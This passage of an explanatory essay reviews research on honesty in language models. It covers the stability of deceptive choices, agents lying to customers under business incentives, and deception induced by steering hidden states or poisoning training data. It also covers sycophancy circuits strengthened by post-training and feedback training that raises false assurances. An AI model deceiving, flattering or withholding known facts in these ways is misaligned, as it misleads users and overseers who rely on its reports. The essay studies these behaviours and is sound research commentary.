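The researchers' explanation is that deceptive choices are less stable than honest ones. They tested this in three ways: they reworded the dilemmas and reordered the options, had a model reason about the same dilemma several times with some randomness in its choice of words, and added small random numbers (noise) to the model's hidden state while it reasoned. In all three tests, deceptive choices flipped to honest ones more often than the reverse.

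Yuan and colleagues explain this with geometry. They treat each hidden state as a point in a space with many dimensions. In their account, the points that lead to an honest answer form a large region, and those that lead to a deceptive answer form small islands. Each reasoning token moves the model to a new point, so a model that starts on an island is likely to leave it, while one that starts in the large region will probably stay there.

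But honest choices would flip less often even without any such geometry, simply because there are more of them. Suppose that a model chooses honesty in 80 of 100 dilemmas, and again in 80 when it repeats the exercise. If eight choices have flipped from honest to deceptive, another eight must have flipped the other way, or the total would have changed. The flip rates are then

honest choices: 8 / 80 = 10%

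deceptive choices: 8 / 20 = 40%.

Deceptive choices flip four times as often as honest ones, although repetition has not made the model more honest. This is clearest when the model repeats its reasoning, because the first attempt is no different in kind from the later ones. Showing that deceptive choices are especially fragile would require either a disturbance that raises the total number of honest choices or deceptive choices that flip more often than their rarity predicts. Noise could provide such evidence, but it mostly had no effect when models answered without reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because they could add it only once, instead of at every token.

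The results of two further tests are harder to explain by the number of honest choices. In one, the researchers took reasoning that had changed a small Gemma model's answer, half the time from honest to deceptive and half the time the reverse, and made the model answer after every sentence. It kept the honest answer for longer stretches than the deceptive one, even in reasoning that ended in deception.

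In the other, they took two pieces of reasoning that had led to the same choice and gradually blended the hidden state at the end of one into that at the end of the other. If all the points between them give the same answer, the two states probably belong to one connected region. The results without added noise were:

| Model | Honest pairs that stayed honest throughout | Deceptive pairs that stayed deceptive throughout |
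|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |

Two of the four models fit the picture of islands, and the other two differ only once the researchers add noise. Even where the picture fits, it describes how the answers are arranged inside a trained model but doesn't explain how that arrangement arose.

### Recommending honesty and reporting the truth

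The models in these dilemmas recommended what somebody should do, and people had decided in advance which option counted as honest. No model had to report information that its questioner lacked. A human simulator could do very well on such a test. It would give the answer its overseers would consider right about whether to credit the teammate, and most of them would probably favour honesty. The same system would still report that the diamond was in the vault.

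*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to testing reports. It tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answered a question with no customer present, such as whether the customer was entitled to a refund. The model then received a private business reason to avoid paying, but no instruction to lie. A later denial counted as a lie only if the model's first answer had been correct. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of business. So knowing the answer doesn't guarantee an honest report, though this test too is about Boris, who knows the truth and has a motive to hide it.

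More reasoning doesn't always go with more honesty either, as the reasoning models in Taylor and Bergen's competitive game showed. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) study reasoning models that mislead people in pursuit of a goal. By adjusting the models' hidden states, they produced deception that suited the situation in 40% of attempts, without asking the models to deceive. This shows that a model can reason at length and still deceive, but not that the reasoning caused the deception.

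The games and the dilemmas may have produced different results because the competitive game awarded points for a successful false message, while nobody told the models in the dilemmas to maximise the money. Thinking longer may help a model do whatever it is already inclined to do.

### Honesty that developers put there

One likely source of such an inclination is post-training, in which developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. Yuan and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and they ask whether post-training might make deceptive states fragile. They also point out that their dilemmas set honesty against other values, so post-training may not always favour the honest option. If post-training does explain this fragility, the models' honest choices reflect what developers rewarded and aren't evidence that models would be honest without those rewards.

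Further training can change how honest a model is. In the customer-service study, training for honesty significantly reduced lying. Rewards that favoured the business did not significantly increase it, which suggests that the models' existing honesty was somewhat hard to train away.

Models differ in how much bad training data it takes to make them less honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed examples of bad behaviour into ordinary training data. When these examples made up 1% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25% lower on a measure of honesty. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear increase in deception until they made up about 30%.

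Even training that isn't about honesty may make models more honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Chinese models that withhold facts they know. Training them on ordinary chat data gave high honesty scores. But when the researchers had another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrite the answers in that data, the benefit almost disappeared. The original data may therefore have taught the models different values about what to disclose rather than a general habit of honesty.

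Post-training doesn't make models reliably honest, however. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models talk to each other in tasks such as persuading a buyer to view a house. They propose measuring deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, which also captures misleading statements that aren't false. Models trained on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%, perhaps partly because some tasks reward deception, as when a seller benefits from a flattering description. A model the researchers trained with a reward that discouraged deception deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models.

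*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how post-training affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what someone has said even when it is wrong. It compares the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, using prompts that stated a wrong answer as fact. The heads that retrieve the right answer hardly changed. Among those that carry the stated opinion, the ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much influence after training (an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051). The base model already had this mechanism, and post-training strengthened it. This change is worrying in a system that might come to tell its overseers what they already believe.

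*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how training on human ratings changed the claims of a small Llama model. In some cases the model had been told that the truth was unfavourable, just as Boris knows about the crash. In others it had no information either way, like Clara. Before training, it made a favourable claim in 11.8% of the unfavourable cases and 20.9% of the unknown ones. After training, those rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Rewarding people's approval made both kinds of false assurance common, and the increase was larger when the model had no information to conceal.
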